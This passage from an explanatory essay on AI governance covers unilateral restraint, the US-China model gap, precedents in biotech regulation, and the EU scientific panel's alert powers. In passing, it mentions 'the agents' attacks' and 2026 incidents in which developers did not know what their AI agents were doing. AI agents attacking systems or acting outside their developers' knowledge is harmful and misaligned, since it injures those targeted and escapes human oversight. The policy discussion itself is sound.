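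Abiri replies that a lead gained by dropping safety rules would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But that figure also supports his opponents' case, since rivals who catch up so quickly can soon build whatever a cautious country declines to build. Alexander's objection is strongest against one company or country stopping alone. It is much weaker against a rule that binds every developer wanting to sell in Europe, or a halt that the United States and China could both verify.

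### Scientists who raise the alarm

If governments have to enforce restraints, scientists could still tell them when to start. Corrêa and colleagues see bioethics as a success largely because its debates shaped laws, such as the bans on human cloning. Advising governments would be easier for AI researchers than restraining the field themselves, since they would not need to control the companies or get everyone in their field to agree.

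Recombinant DNA fits this picture fairly well, since the guidelines that Berg's group asked for became a condition of federal grants and then law in Cambridge. Germline editing is a weaker example, because many national bans came before the scientists' appeals, and China's came after a scandal that journalists exposed. American drug law also followed deaths and injuries, so legislators may not respond much to a warning without visible harm.

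By 2026, AI researchers had received warnings and seen harm. Trahan's revised bill would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones, much as Chan and colleagues suggested in September. Their paper may have influenced her, but the agents' attacks and the election may have too. By early December, Congress had not passed any limit on frontier training.

The EU has given scientists a more formal role. If the scientific panel that advises the AI Office issues an alert about a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model. Yoshua Bengio is a member, and according to Punto Informatico the office followed the panel's advice when it sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel can act without agreement from every AI researcher, and its alerts, unlike an open letter, have legal consequences.

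However, its members can only warn about what they know. Biologists could raise the alarm in 1973 because Herbert Boyer had told them about his work. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press, and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing. Company employees will probably be the first to notice the next danger. California's law protects some of them if they report it, and the Utah bill that the White House opposed would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.
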